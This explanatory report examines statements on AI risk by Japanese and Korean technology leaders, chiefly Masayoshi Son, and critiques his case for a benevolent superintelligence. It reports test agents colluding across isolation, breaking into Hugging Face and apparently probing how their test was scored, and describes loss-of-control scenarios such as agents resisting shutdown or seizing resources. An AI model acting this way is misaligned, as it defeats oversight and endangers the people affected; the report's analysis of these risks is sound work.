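# What Japanese and Korean Technology Leaders Say About AI Risk

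## Who are these companies, and what counts as a statement about extreme AI risk?

Several of the largest technology companies in Japan and South Korea develop artificial intelligence (AI), finance other companies' work on it, or make the chips it runs on. Some of their leaders have taken public positions on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Masayoshi Son, the founder and head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicts an AI far more capable than any human and expects it to be benevolent. The Korean companies Naver and Samsung signed voluntary promises about severe AI risks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026.

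### What each company does in AI

SoftBank matters in AI mainly as an owner and a builder. It holds about 13 percent of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In October 2026 it paid the last installment of a $30 billion investment, bringing its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), the February announcement of the deal, gives the same figures.

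Observer reports that in August, subsidiaries of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, also signed 20-year leases to provide an OpenAI affiliate with about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity. A joint venture between SoftBank and OpenAI sells AI tools to Japanese businesses. SoftBank has borrowed $10 billion on terms tied to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares, so a steep fall in that value could force it to post collateral or repay early. Son told an audience in Tokyo on 18 November that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, because SoftBank had already begun to back OpenAI. He therefore speaks about the dangers of AI as the head of a company with a very large interest in one developer's success.

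LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of Korea's LG group, builds its own models. On 9 November 2026 it opened its latest, K-EXAONE 2.5, to outside developers for free. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) gives the company's own test results, in which the model scored 74.6 points at automating office software, about the same as the 74.9 of China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Lee (이, 2026) advised caution in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, written for the Korean news site Newspim, because LG ran the tests itself and V4.1 Flash is a lightweight model, not DeepSeek's best. Another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, beat LG's on three of the four tests of how well models carry out tasks on their own.

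SK Telecom, a mobile operator in the SK group, released its current main model, A.X K2, in July. It has 688 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion (Seo [서], 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). Both companies let anyone download these models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and use them commercially. They are competing with the start-up Upstage in a government programme for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing capacity under national control. The science ministry will choose two of the three as finalists in February 2027.

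Naver runs a leading Korean search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X family of models. Its December 2025 reasoning model, HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, came second among Korean models on an international index at the time, one point behind the leader, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. Kakao, which owns the messaging service KakaoTalk, develops the Kanana models. Samsung Electronics has in-house models called Gauss, but its importance in AI comes from its phones and memory chips. Sakana AI is a Tokyo research company best known for *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system that proposes research ideas, runs experiments on them and writes up the results.

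### How far they stand behind the leading American models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of nine tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. In November 2026, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14 (Artificial Analysis, *Solar Pro 4*), while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already replaced with a newer version, scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*).

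The gap of 43 points may overstate how far behind Korea is, because Solar Pro 4 was not the strongest Korean model when Artificial Analysis compared several of them in August. Kim (2026) reported in *AAII* that Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47, ahead of Solar Pro 4 at 42, SK Telecom's A.X K2 at 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 at 31. Money Today (2026) compared these scores with 63 for an Anthropic model, which puts the best Korean model 16 points behind.

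Solar Pro 4 looks worse in November than in August because Artificial Analysis changed its tests, not because the model declined. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (Seo (서, 2026)) lists the August tests, which included science questions and the comprehension of long texts. Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to long practical tasks, such as research done through a command line. Seo also quotes an industry official who warns that tuning a model to particular tests can leave it weaker in ordinary use. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on what the tests measure, though its direction does not.

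In the August results, Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 had the highest scores of any models from outside the United States and China. Any Japanese model on the index therefore scored at most 42, at least 21 points behind the Anthropic model.

Some of the praise for Korean AI seems at odds with these numbers. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described South Korea's models as top-tier, and Artificial Analysis itself called the country a clear third in the world. Korea also came third in Stanford University's count of notable models launched in 2025, after the United States with 50 and China with 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Money Today explained that third place reflects how many competitive developers Korea has, not that any one Korean model rivals the American leaders. Kim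 noted that Korea's national models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest American companies' models have several trillion.

### What the basic terms mean

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were clear examples. None of the companies described above makes a frontier model, although SoftBank owns part of a company that does and LG hopes to reach "frontier-level performance" by January 2027. When their leaders talk about the most dangerous AI, they are mostly talking about other companies' systems or ones that do not yet exist.

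An extreme risk is the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over society. For example, someone could use AI to design a virus that kills millions of people. The definition excludes harms such as biased hiring software, however serious they are for the applicants. The distinction matters because executives often say "AI safety" or "responsible AI" when they mean false information, privacy or copyright.

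Misuse is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do serious harm, such as a terrorist group getting instructions for making a nerve agent from a chatbot. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might copy itself onto outside computers and keep working after its operators try to shut it down. A company can limit misuse by checking who its customers are and training its models to refuse certain requests. These measures do little about a system that its developer cannot stop, so a leader who mentions only misuse has not addressed a large part of extreme AI risk.

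Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than any human. A single system that was better than every laboratory in the world at designing medicines, and better than every army at planning a war, would qualify. Son has described ASI as 10,000 times as intelligent as humans. He also makes morality part of the definition, writing in his yearly letter to investors, *CEO Message* (Son, 2026), that ASI must operate "in harmony with human reason and morality". Under that definition, a vastly intelligent but hostile machine would not count as ASI, so readers who assume the ordinary meaning will take some of his statements as stronger claims about safety than they are.

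### The events of 2026

Loss of control became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the research organisation METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Employees addressed the speed of AI development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed, according to *Sam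 Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). These events affected the Japanese and Korean companies directly, since SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and LG and SK Telecom distribute their models through Hugging Face. They also make the date of a statement important. Son signed his optimistic letter to investors on 24 June, less than three weeks before the break-in, so it cannot be read as his response to the attack.

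### Four kinds of statement

Executives and companies have made four kinds of on-the-record statements about AI risk: forecasts, signed promises, company documents and spoken remarks. These overlap somewhat (Son's letter is a company document full of forecasts), but they support different conclusions.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and others can check it only if it has a date and an observable outcome. Son's target for SoftBank, a net asset value of ¥1 quadrillion in 2042, has both. His expectation that humanity will become "richer, freer, and happier" has no date, and it depends on people using ASI in the right way. If things went badly, he could say that people had used it in the wrong way.

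Forecasts are better evidence of belief when the speaker has staked money on them. SoftBank's $64.6 billion is good evidence that Son expects AI to become very powerful and OpenAI to become very profitable, but weak evidence that he thinks AI is safe, because an investor can expect both large profits and grave danger from the same technology. His audience also matters, since he was writing to shareholders in a letter that also rejects the idea of an AI bubble.

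When a company signs a promise, it states in advance what it will do, and outsiders can later compare its conduct with the text. The exact wording matters, as two agreements made in Seoul in May 2024 show. On 21 May, 16 organisations, including Naver and Samsung, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* summarises these as a promise not to develop highly advanced AI beyond human control if the companies cannot reduce the risks. A day later, 14 companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which covers matters such as marking AI-generated content, developing international standards and sharing the benefits of AI. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Kakao signed only the pledge. It would be true to say that all five Korean companies "signed up to AI safety in Seoul", but this would hide the fact that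 only Naver and Samsung made the promise about AI beyond human control.

Both agreements are voluntary. By signing, a company showed that it was willing to accept the wording in public, alongside its competitors and in front of its government. Because the text had to be acceptable to many parties, a signature does not prove that anyone in the company shares the worry behind it.

A company document can give more detail. The most relevant type is the safety framework, in which a company sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits the risks of its AI. A good framework names the people who decide and the level of risk at which they must hold a model back, so outsiders can check the company's conduct against it. The weakness is that the company writes the rules, usually judges its own compliance and can revise the text when it likes. LG's test scores may be accurate, but they have a similar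 weakness because LG chose which models to compare.

Spoken remarks commit a company to less than any other kind of statement. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, told the Seoul summit by video that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation", The Korea Times reported. In the passage the newspaper quoted, he did not mention loss of control or say what Samsung itself would do about misuse. The greeting was short, so the omission does not show that he had never considered loss of control. Remarks are more informative when an executive answers a question he did not choose, or repeats the same point over several years to different audiences.

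Most of these people speak Japanese or Korean, and the English versions that reach foreign readers vary widely in quality. When the Korean telephone company KT announced a test result for its model Mideum K in January 2026, Digital Today printed the name correctly in English. Star News Korea (2026) used an AI translation that turned the name into "Trust: Um K" (*mideum* is Korean for trust) and LG's Exaone into "LG Exem". The Asia Business Daily's headline about Naver has a subtler translation problem in the word "inference". The Korean word *churon* can mean either inference, which in AI means running a finished model, or reasoning, which set Naver's model apart.

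Readers can catch a wrong product name by looking it up, but they can't tell from a translation alone that a "perhaps" was dropped or a "could" became a "will". In a sentence about catastrophe, such a change can reverse the speaker's meaning. Japanese and Korean also often omit the subject of a sentence, so the translator has to decide whether an executive meant himself, his company or humanity. SoftBank's own English version of Son's letter is safer to quote than a newspaper's rendering of a speech, but one passage is still hard to interpret. Son asks readers to understand ASI "not simply as Superintelligence" but as "Superintelligence in a broader, more human-centered sense". Japanese has two words that English usually renders as "intelligence". *Chinō* is the ability to think and solve problems, while *chisei* is closer to intellect and can suggest good judgment. The English alone doesn't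 show whether Son was using both words or stretching one to cover both ideas.

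## What has Masayoshi Son predicted, and how has he spoken of danger?

For almost ten years, Son has predicted that machines will become smarter than people, and each new date he gives is usually earlier than the last. He has said much less about danger. He gave his clearest warning in a speech in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, but in an interview published within about ten days of it, he argued against slowing AI down.

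### The forecasts from 2017 to 2026

At the Mobile World Congress telecoms trade fair in Barcelona in February 2017, Son predicted that computers would reach an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, compared with the human average of 100.

Son gave nearer dates in October 2023 at SoftBank World, his company's yearly business conference. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that surpasses people in almost every field, would arrive within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as all humanity combined. He expected artificial superintelligence (ASI) to follow in about 20 years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000.

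Eight months later, in June 2024, he brought both dates forward. He told SoftBank's shareholders that AGI would arrive in three to five years and that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than humans in ten, according to *Πιο έξυπνη από τον άνθρωπο η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μέχρι το 2034*, a report in the Greek newspaper Kathimerini that draws on CNBC. He now expected AGI to be only one to ten times as intelligent as humans and thought people could live with it much as before. He thought ASI would change far more, and imagined many such models interacting like the neurons in a brain.

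He also told the meeting that he believed he was born to bring ASI about. "I am super serious about it," he said, in the English version that Daniel (2024) used in the headline of *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*. SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), the company's document for the 21 June meeting, opens with a routine notice that its forward-looking statements do not guarantee future results. Son's forecasts reach shareholders alongside the company's plans, and they serve partly as arguments for holding its shares.

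In January 2025 Son stood beside Donald Trump to announce Stargate, a plan by SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI to build AI data centres in the United States. In a clip that WBUR (2025) broadcast, he said AGI "is coming very, very soon" and that ASI would follow, but he gave no year for either. At SoftBank's shareholders' meeting that June, he said the company aimed to become the largest provider of ASI platforms within ten years. This business target makes sense only if ASI exists by about 2035. The title of his 2026 letter to investors includes the aim without the date.

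The largest recent change in Son's forecast came in the first days of June 2026, when he told CNBC that superintelligence might be about two years away. He had earlier said it could take up to ten (Farhath, 2026, *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner*). He reasoned that AI itself would build OpenAI's next model because human engineers would no longer be smart enough. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* (2026), a reprint of the same story, adds that he had called the AI revolution up to 50 times bigger than the dot-com boom.

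At another shareholder meeting on 24 June, Son said AI was only at its beginning and asked shareholders for another 10 to 15 years, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'*. That would take him well past the date he had given CNBC for superintelligence.

On 14 July, Son told executives in Tokyo that about 20 percent of the world's GDP would come from AI-related industries in 2040, as Ono (2026) reported in *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*. By October he was saying "at least" 20 percent, or $46 trillion.

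The last entry has the weakest support. In a podcast by the American investment firm Blackstone, released in October 2026, the host, Christine Anderson, reminded Son of his claim that AI could be 10,000 times smarter than humans, perhaps within ten years, and asked whether the timetable had sped up. According to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a long Chinese account on a financial news site, Son replied that an AI a thousand times smarter is beyond doubt, however one defines it, and that it will start to innovate. He did not answer the question about timing, but the site's summary combines his figure of a thousand with Anderson's ten years and presents the result as his prediction.

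| Date | Venue | What he predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Mobile World Congress, Barcelona | Computers with an IQ of 10,000 | 30 years (2047) |
| October 2023 | SoftBank World | AGI ten times as intelligent as all humanity | Within 10 years (2033) |
| October 2023 | SoftBank World | ASI 10,000 times as intelligent as humans | About 20 years (2043) |
| June 2024 | Shareholders' meeting | AGI one to ten times as intelligent as humans | 3 to 5 years (2027 to 2029) |
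| June 2024 | Shareholders' meeting | ASI 10,000 times as intelligent as humans | 10 years (2034) |
| January 2025 | Stargate announcement | AGI, then ASI | "Very, very soon" for AGI |
| June 2025 | Shareholders' meeting | SoftBank as the largest ASI platform provider | Within 10 years (2035) |
| June 2026 | CNBC interview | Superintelligence | About 2 years (2028) |
| June 2026 | Shareholders' meeting | AI "just the beginning" | None |
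| July 2026 | Company event, Tokyo | AI-related industries at about 20 percent of world GDP | 2040 |
| October 2026 | Blackstone podcast | AI 1,000 times smarter than humans | None of his own |

### What the moving dates are worth

Son moved his expected date for ASI nine years earlier between October 2023 and June 2024, and about six years earlier again over the following two years. He also moved his date for AGI from 2033 to somewhere between 2027 and 2029. AI did improve quickly over this period, and faster progress than he expected would justify earlier dates. But Son is also raising money for AI, which gives him a reason to say that AGI and ASI are close. He hasn't published a model or calculation behind any of the dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each influence contributed.

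Son treats long forecasts as provisional. He told Anderson that nobody knows exactly what will happen in ten years, and that he and his colleagues discuss their ten-year picture every day and often change it the next. He also advised investors to dream big because people achieve, on average, about 70 percent of what they aim for. If he applies that rule to his own numbers, some of them are closer to targets than estimates. Blackstone's chairman, Stephen Schwarzman, who spoke after the interview, praised Son's foresight but added that his timing is sometimes poor and that this doesn't bother him.

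As of December 2026, none of the deadlines has passed. The earliest is 2027, the early end of his range for AGI, followed by mid-2028 for superintelligence. Son, now 69, says an earlier prediction was exactly right. He told Anderson that at 17 he saw a photograph of a microprocessor, wept in the street, and predicted that such chips would outdo the human brain in about 50 years. The evidence for that forecast is his own memory, and his claim that it came true is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2024 that AI smarter than humans was still three to five years away.

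### Whether "10,000 times smarter" can be measured

Psychologists have no unit for measuring one mind as 10,000 times more intelligent than another. IQ scores rank people against each other. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 130 places someone in roughly the top 2 percent of the population, but does not mean they are 30 percent more intelligent than average. The IQ of 10,000 that Son predicted in Barcelona would be 660 standard deviations above the average, where there are no people to rank the computer against.

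It is also unclear whom Son is comparing AI with. In 2023 it was the whole of humanity, but in Kathimerini's account of the 2024 meeting it was any human genius. If intelligence could simply be added up, which is doubtful, the AGI of 2023, at ten times the intelligence of 8 billion people, would equal 80 billion people. The ASI of 2024 would equal only 10,000, or one eight-millionth as many. Taken literally, the 2023 AGI would therefore be far more intelligent than the 2024 ASI, although Son clearly regards ASI as the greater.

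Some narrower meanings would be testable. If the figure referred to speed, an AI 10,000 times faster than a researcher would finish a year's work in about 53 minutes, but Son hasn't said he means speed. In December 2025 he instead compared humans to fish next to super AI, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. He may have been thinking of brain size. Biologists can count neurons, but the count isn't a reliable measure of intelligence across species, since an elephant has about three times as many as a person.

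By "10,000 times", Son probably means "vastly more". He casually switched to 1,000 in the podcast, with the remark about however one defines it, and a tenfold cut would matter a great deal if the number were an estimate. On this reading, he is forecasting that AI will far exceed people by a certain date, which is a meaningful claim, but he hasn't supplied a test for it. He came closer when he told Anderson that such AI would cure diseases such as cancer, end road accidents, and predict natural disasters, though he gave no dates for these.

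The GDP forecast is easier to check because governments publish the figures, although someone would have to decide which industries count as "AI-related". Son told the Tokyo audience that if AI revenue reached 20 percent of world GDP, spending 800 trillion yen a year on AI would be "a rounding error", as quoted in The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. That spending, about $5 trillion, is roughly 11 percent of the $46 trillion he expects.

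### How he has spoken of doubters

At SoftBank World in 2023, Son urged Japanese businesses to adopt AI and compared those who would refuse it and fall behind to goldfish. Fortune (2023) ended its October article on Son and AGI with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who also expected machines to become much more intelligent than people but asked, "How do we survive that?" Son's remark does not address that question, because a company can adopt AI eagerly and still have no control over a superintelligence.

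By 2026 Son's main opponents were people who thought investors had overpaid for AI. "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble," he told shareholders on 24 June, according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). The Next Web attributes "blasphemy" and "insult" to different occasions and describes an escalation between them. AsiaOne reports both words from the same meeting, so they may well be two translations of one remark.

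Son went further in his Tokyo speech of 14 July, telling executives that "Those who refuse to evolve are closing down their world" and "Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward." The second remark draws on a Japanese saying about a man who spits at heaven and is hit in the face by his own spit. Ono's report shows that the remark was about the fear that data centres and chip companies would not earn enough to justify their cost, though out of context it reads like an attack on anyone who calls AI dangerous. Son had just called it foolish to ask whether AI was a bubble, and he compared such doubts to questioning the use of cars and planes.

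It would therefore be a mistake to cite the July speech as Son's reply to safety researchers, whose beliefs are nearly opposite to those of the bubble sceptics. An investor who sees a bubble thinks Son overrates what AI will do, or at least what it will earn, while someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence accepts his forecast and worries about what follows. Son has often answered people who underrate AI, but his remarks about doubters do not address people who agree with him about its power and are frightened by it.

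### The Kyoto speech

On 4 October 2026 Son spoke in Kyoto at an event on the sidelines of the Science and Technology in Society forum, alongside Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser on science and technology. He said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and told the audience, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." Both quotations appear in NDTV's *'Superintelligence Can Become Super Dangerous': SoftBank Chief On AI Risks*, a syndicated article that describes his concern about safety as uncharacteristic caution. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, attributes the original report to Bloomberg.

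Son's "wrong hands" remark is a plain warning about misuse, but in the quoted passages he did not say whose hands he meant. He could have meant terrorists, criminals or a hostile government. The remedies differ, because a developer can refuse to serve a criminal but can do little about a state that trains its own models.

Son's sentence about humans fighting humans refers to rivalry between countries. He wanted countries to build trust so that they could control the technology together. The setting was political because Kratsios had come to announce a US-led declaration on using AI to speed up science. Seventeen countries endorsed it, including Japan and South Korea, but China was not on the initial list. A plan to control superintelligence through trust between nations would eventually have to include China, and the reports do not quote Son on how to do that.

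Son's call for countries to cooperate on AI is well supported, but the claim that he asked for joint regulation rests on one newspaper's paraphrase. Business Today's *Superintelligence could trun 'super dangerous' says SoftBank's Masayoshi Son*, which credits Bloomberg, reports that he called on governments to regulate AI together and put safeguards in place. The syndicated text at NDTV reports that he asked countries to build trust and work together to control the threat, but it doesn't use the words "regulate" or "safeguards". Constantin's account is similar. Business Today may have had a fuller version of the story, or it may have expanded "control" into "regulate".

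The word "superintelligence" is somewhat ambiguous here. Constantin points out that the American declaration never mentions artificial intelligence, because Washington has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for the technology. If Son was following his hosts' usage, his warning covers systems that exist now. But he has used the word for years to mean something far beyond human ability, so he was more likely talking about future systems.

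Son may also have warned about loss of control, but the only evidence is one paraphrase. NDTV reports him as saying that countries must work together "to control the far greater threat from powerful AI models". Here the threat comes from the models themselves, and is presumably "far greater" than the quarrels between humans that he had just mentioned. On this reading, Son was saying that people must stop fighting one another because AI threatens them all, which would come close to such a warning. But the wording is the reporter's, and Son may have meant only that powerful models make wars and crimes between humans much worse. The article mentions recent security breaches by AI models as background to the speech, but does not quote him on them.

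In the published quotations from his Kyoto warning, Son speaks of misuse and rivalry between states. The warning may also cover loss of control, but the quotations don't establish that.

### The interview against slowing down

In the Blackstone podcast, released around 13 October, Anderson told Son that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. She asked whether he agreed. Son answered that he did not favour slowing down, because technological progress was the solution to such problems.

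Son compared AI to cars. He argued that society kept driving but made rules: drivers must not drink, must stop at red lights and must keep to one side of the road. He said AI needs similar rules and manners. People should not use it for cyberattacks, and defenders should use technology to stop those who do. He added that AI agents, like people, should not misbehave, and that developers must teach them what is wrong and create good-hearted agents that make people happier. He then returned to the subject of speed and said that everyone should go all out, with good intentions.

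Son's exact words are uncertain. 华尔街见闻 printed a rough Chinese translation. In it, Son discusses the idea that people who use alcohol stop using their brains, but he must have said AI. The English summary, nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), credits him with predictions about longer lives, personal education and a gradual "big step up" for humanity, all of which the Chinese account attributes to Schwarzman. But both versions agree that Son wants to accelerate, wants rules, and expects technology to deal with cyberattacks and misbehaving agents.

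Son may have recorded the Blackstone podcast before he spoke in Kyoto, so it isn't clear that he was retreating from the speech once he was back among investors. Neither account includes the recording date. Son gives his age as 69, which he reached in August, so the recording could be several weeks older than the speech. If it is, the Kyoto speech was his later and more cautious statement.

### Whether the two positions are consistent

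Son's statements in Kyoto and on the podcast are consistent in principle, because someone can want international rules for AI and also want companies to develop it as fast as those rules allow. Son did not ask for a pause in the Kyoto quotations, and he did not reject regulation in the podcast.

The difficulty appears when safety work falls behind. A red light, one of Son's own examples, makes drivers stop until it is safe to go on. A comparable rule for AI might forbid a company to train or release a more powerful model until it could show that its present one stayed under control. Such a rule would slow development whenever the company failed to show this. If Son would accept it, he favours slowing down in some circumstances. Otherwise, he wants only safeguards that cause no delay, whereas Anderson asked about the case where they do.

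He didn't settle this on either occasion. The second answer seems more likely because he could have named an exception on the podcast but instead repeated that there should be no slowing down. This position also differed from that of Sam Altman, who had backed Dario Amodei's call to pace development.

Oddly, Son discussed loss of control more openly in the optimistic interview than in the cautious speech. The agents he described to Anderson misbehave without a malicious person directing them, so he accepts that the problem exists. But he describes it as a problem of upbringing, to be handled by teaching agents right from wrong. He doesn't discuss an agent that learns what people want to hear and behaves differently when nobody is checking. He also doesn't connect the problem with his June forecast that humans would soon not be smart enough to build OpenAI's models, although people who can't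 build a system may also struggle to inspect it.

### After October

Son's next widely reported appearance was the Nikkei event in Tokyo on 18 November, where he talked mostly about money. He called passing up an investment in Anthropic a mistake and said of Amodei, "I thought he was an incredible guy," according to Mint's *Masayoshi Son’s Anthropic regret*. The remarks Mint quotes do not address Amodei's proposals about pace.

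He also responded again to people who call AI a bubble. *Masayoshi Son gesteht*, an article on a German stock-market site, reports him saying that they miss the point and that AI is only at its start. He recalled that SoftBank had been unable to keep investing after the internet bubble burst in 2000, and said that stock market swings should not interrupt preparations for growth this time. The article adds that he expressed no doubts about the technology. Observer reported that SoftBank's shares fell 14.5 percent two days later, as technology stocks dropped across Asia.

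The Kyoto warning does not appear in the coverage of the November event. Mint's article does report that another company, OpenAI, had put off its stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of concerns about the safety of its technology.

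## Does Son's case for a benevolent superintelligence hold up?

Son's reasons for expecting a kind superintelligence do not show that it would be kind. He gives them briefly, across several speeches and letters. The best of them, that AI learns from people, is stronger than he has made it sound. He also moves from saying that superintelligence must be good to saying that it will be, without explaining the step.

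### The argument in his own words

Son's most memorable reason is that AI does not live on protein and so has no need to eat people. He gave it in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in Seoul on 5 December, when he told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that humans would be to AI as goldfish are to humans. "We become fish," he said, according to SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). Two years earlier he had compared only people who refused to adopt AI to goldfish. He meant the new comparison to reassure. He said that people try to make their pets happy and live in peace with them, and he told Lee not to worry, because "They don't need to eat us". Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now".

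Son had given a fuller explanation at SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2024. According to SoftBank Group's Japanese transcript, a shareholder asked whether ASI could have aspirations of its own, and Son said he thought it could. He said that feelings are part of intellectual activity, that dogs and cats have them because of the connections between their neurons, and that ASI, with far more neurons, would almost certainly have them too. He thought GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, already showed something like feelings. He said that feelings, at their most developed, would become aspiration and compassion.

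Another shareholder asked whether ASI could end war. Son said it could, and that he disagreed with the many people who fear AI will wipe out humanity. He was more frightened of a few unusual people with nuclear bombs. He thought ASI would be far wiser and would find ways to protect people from harm.

Son added another reason in his 27 June 2025 letter to shareholders, published in SoftBank Group's annual report. He wrote that an AI more capable than humans "could pose significant risks" if it lacked empathy, but that he did not believe AI was "that foolish", since humanity had created and nurtured it.

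Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI does not eat protein, so it has no reason to harm people.
2. Feelings are part of intelligence, so an AI far more intelligent than people will have them, and at their height they become compassion.
3. People created and nurtured AI, so it will live alongside them as a partner.
4. ASI will therefore be safe for people, and will even protect them.

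### From "must be kind" to "will be kind"

A requirement and a prediction need different support. An engineer who writes that a bridge must carry 40 tonnes has stated a requirement, but the bridge may not meet it. To predict that it will, she needs calculations or a load test.

In the 2025 letter, Son writes that superintelligence alone is not enough and that "We need intelligence imbued with compassion, kindness, and a sense of humanity." He names the danger of an AI without these qualities, then moves from a requirement to a prediction by saying he does not believe AI is that foolish. He supports the prediction with a single sentence about AI's human origins, which ends by saying that AI "should live alongside us as a partner on this planet". "Should" can express an expectation, as in "the train should be here by noon", or a duty. If Son meant a duty, the sentence gives no evidence about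 what AI will do.

Son did the same a year later, writing in his June 2026 letter that ASI "must" be in harmony with human morality and should be "guided by wisdom". He also wrote that he did not believe ASI would replace humans, and described it as a tutor, a research assistant and a support for patients. These are good uses, but a system could do all of them without being wise. Making morality part of the definition of ASI, as Son does, wouldn't stop someone from building a hostile machine that falls outside the definition.

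### Energy and land

Son's argument is weak where it moves from AI having no need to eat us to AI having no reason to harm us. AI does not eat protein, and the people who worry about superintelligence do not expect it to eat anyone. A company that wants a river for electricity may dam it and wipe out the salmon upstream without wanting to eat them or bearing them any ill will.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as getting resources and staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Suppose someone gives a superintelligence the job of finding as many new medicines as possible. More computing power would let it test more molecules, so it has a reason to acquire more computers, the electricity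 to run them, and land for data centres and power stations. People use the same electricity and land, and they can also switch the system off, which would end the search. Unless its goals also give weight to people's interests, the system has a reason to take what they use and to stop them from interfering.

Son's 2026 letter describes a SoftBank site in Ohio with 10 gigawatts of power generation and a data centre of matching size, and a 5-gigawatt data centre in France. A person's food supplies about 100 watts, averaged over the day, so at full load the Ohio data centre would use as much energy as 100 million people get from food. If solar panels supplied it, at roughly 10 watts per square metre of land averaged over the year, they would cover about 1,000 square kilometres. Wheat grown on that land at the world average yield could provide the calories for about 1.4 million people. An AI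 can therefore compete with people for food by using land that could grow it.

Son knows energy is scarce. He told a shareholder in 2024 that power would become one of the biggest bottlenecks, and said in June 2026 that "Power can be a limitation", according to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. Financial News (2026) reported that he named power and data centres as the biggest bottlenecks of the AI era. He was talking about business, and he does not seem to have connected the shortage with his claim that AI and people have nothing to compete for.

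His 2024 answer suggests a reply, because he also said he had high hopes for nuclear fusion and renewable energy. A superintelligence might find so much energy that it had no need to take ours. It might also prefer trade to conflict, as countries often do. Both are possible, and a system with a limited goal, such as finding one medicine, might never need much, though it would still have some reason to avoid being switched off before it finished. But a system with an open-ended goal can always use more energy, and trade is most attractive when fighting would take great effort or bring heavy losses. An AI 10,000 times smarter than people might overpower them with very little of either.

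Instrumental convergence is a claim about the reasons a system would have, so it does not prove that a superintelligence would attack anyone. A system that cared about people could want more electricity without taking theirs. The protein argument fails to show that people would be safe without such care.

### Whether greater intelligence brings kindness

Competition for land would matter much less if intelligence reliably produced kindness. In the same paper, Bostrom argues that it doesn't. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end.

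Suppose an AI's only goal is to reach Son's target for SoftBank, a net asset value of ¥1 quadrillion. A more intelligent version would forecast markets better and understand more exactly what investors, regulators and customers feel. It could use that understanding to help them or to mislead them, whichever raised the net asset value more. Greater intelligence would not by itself change its goal. On this view, Son's word "foolish" is a mistake, because an AI without empathy might not be foolish.

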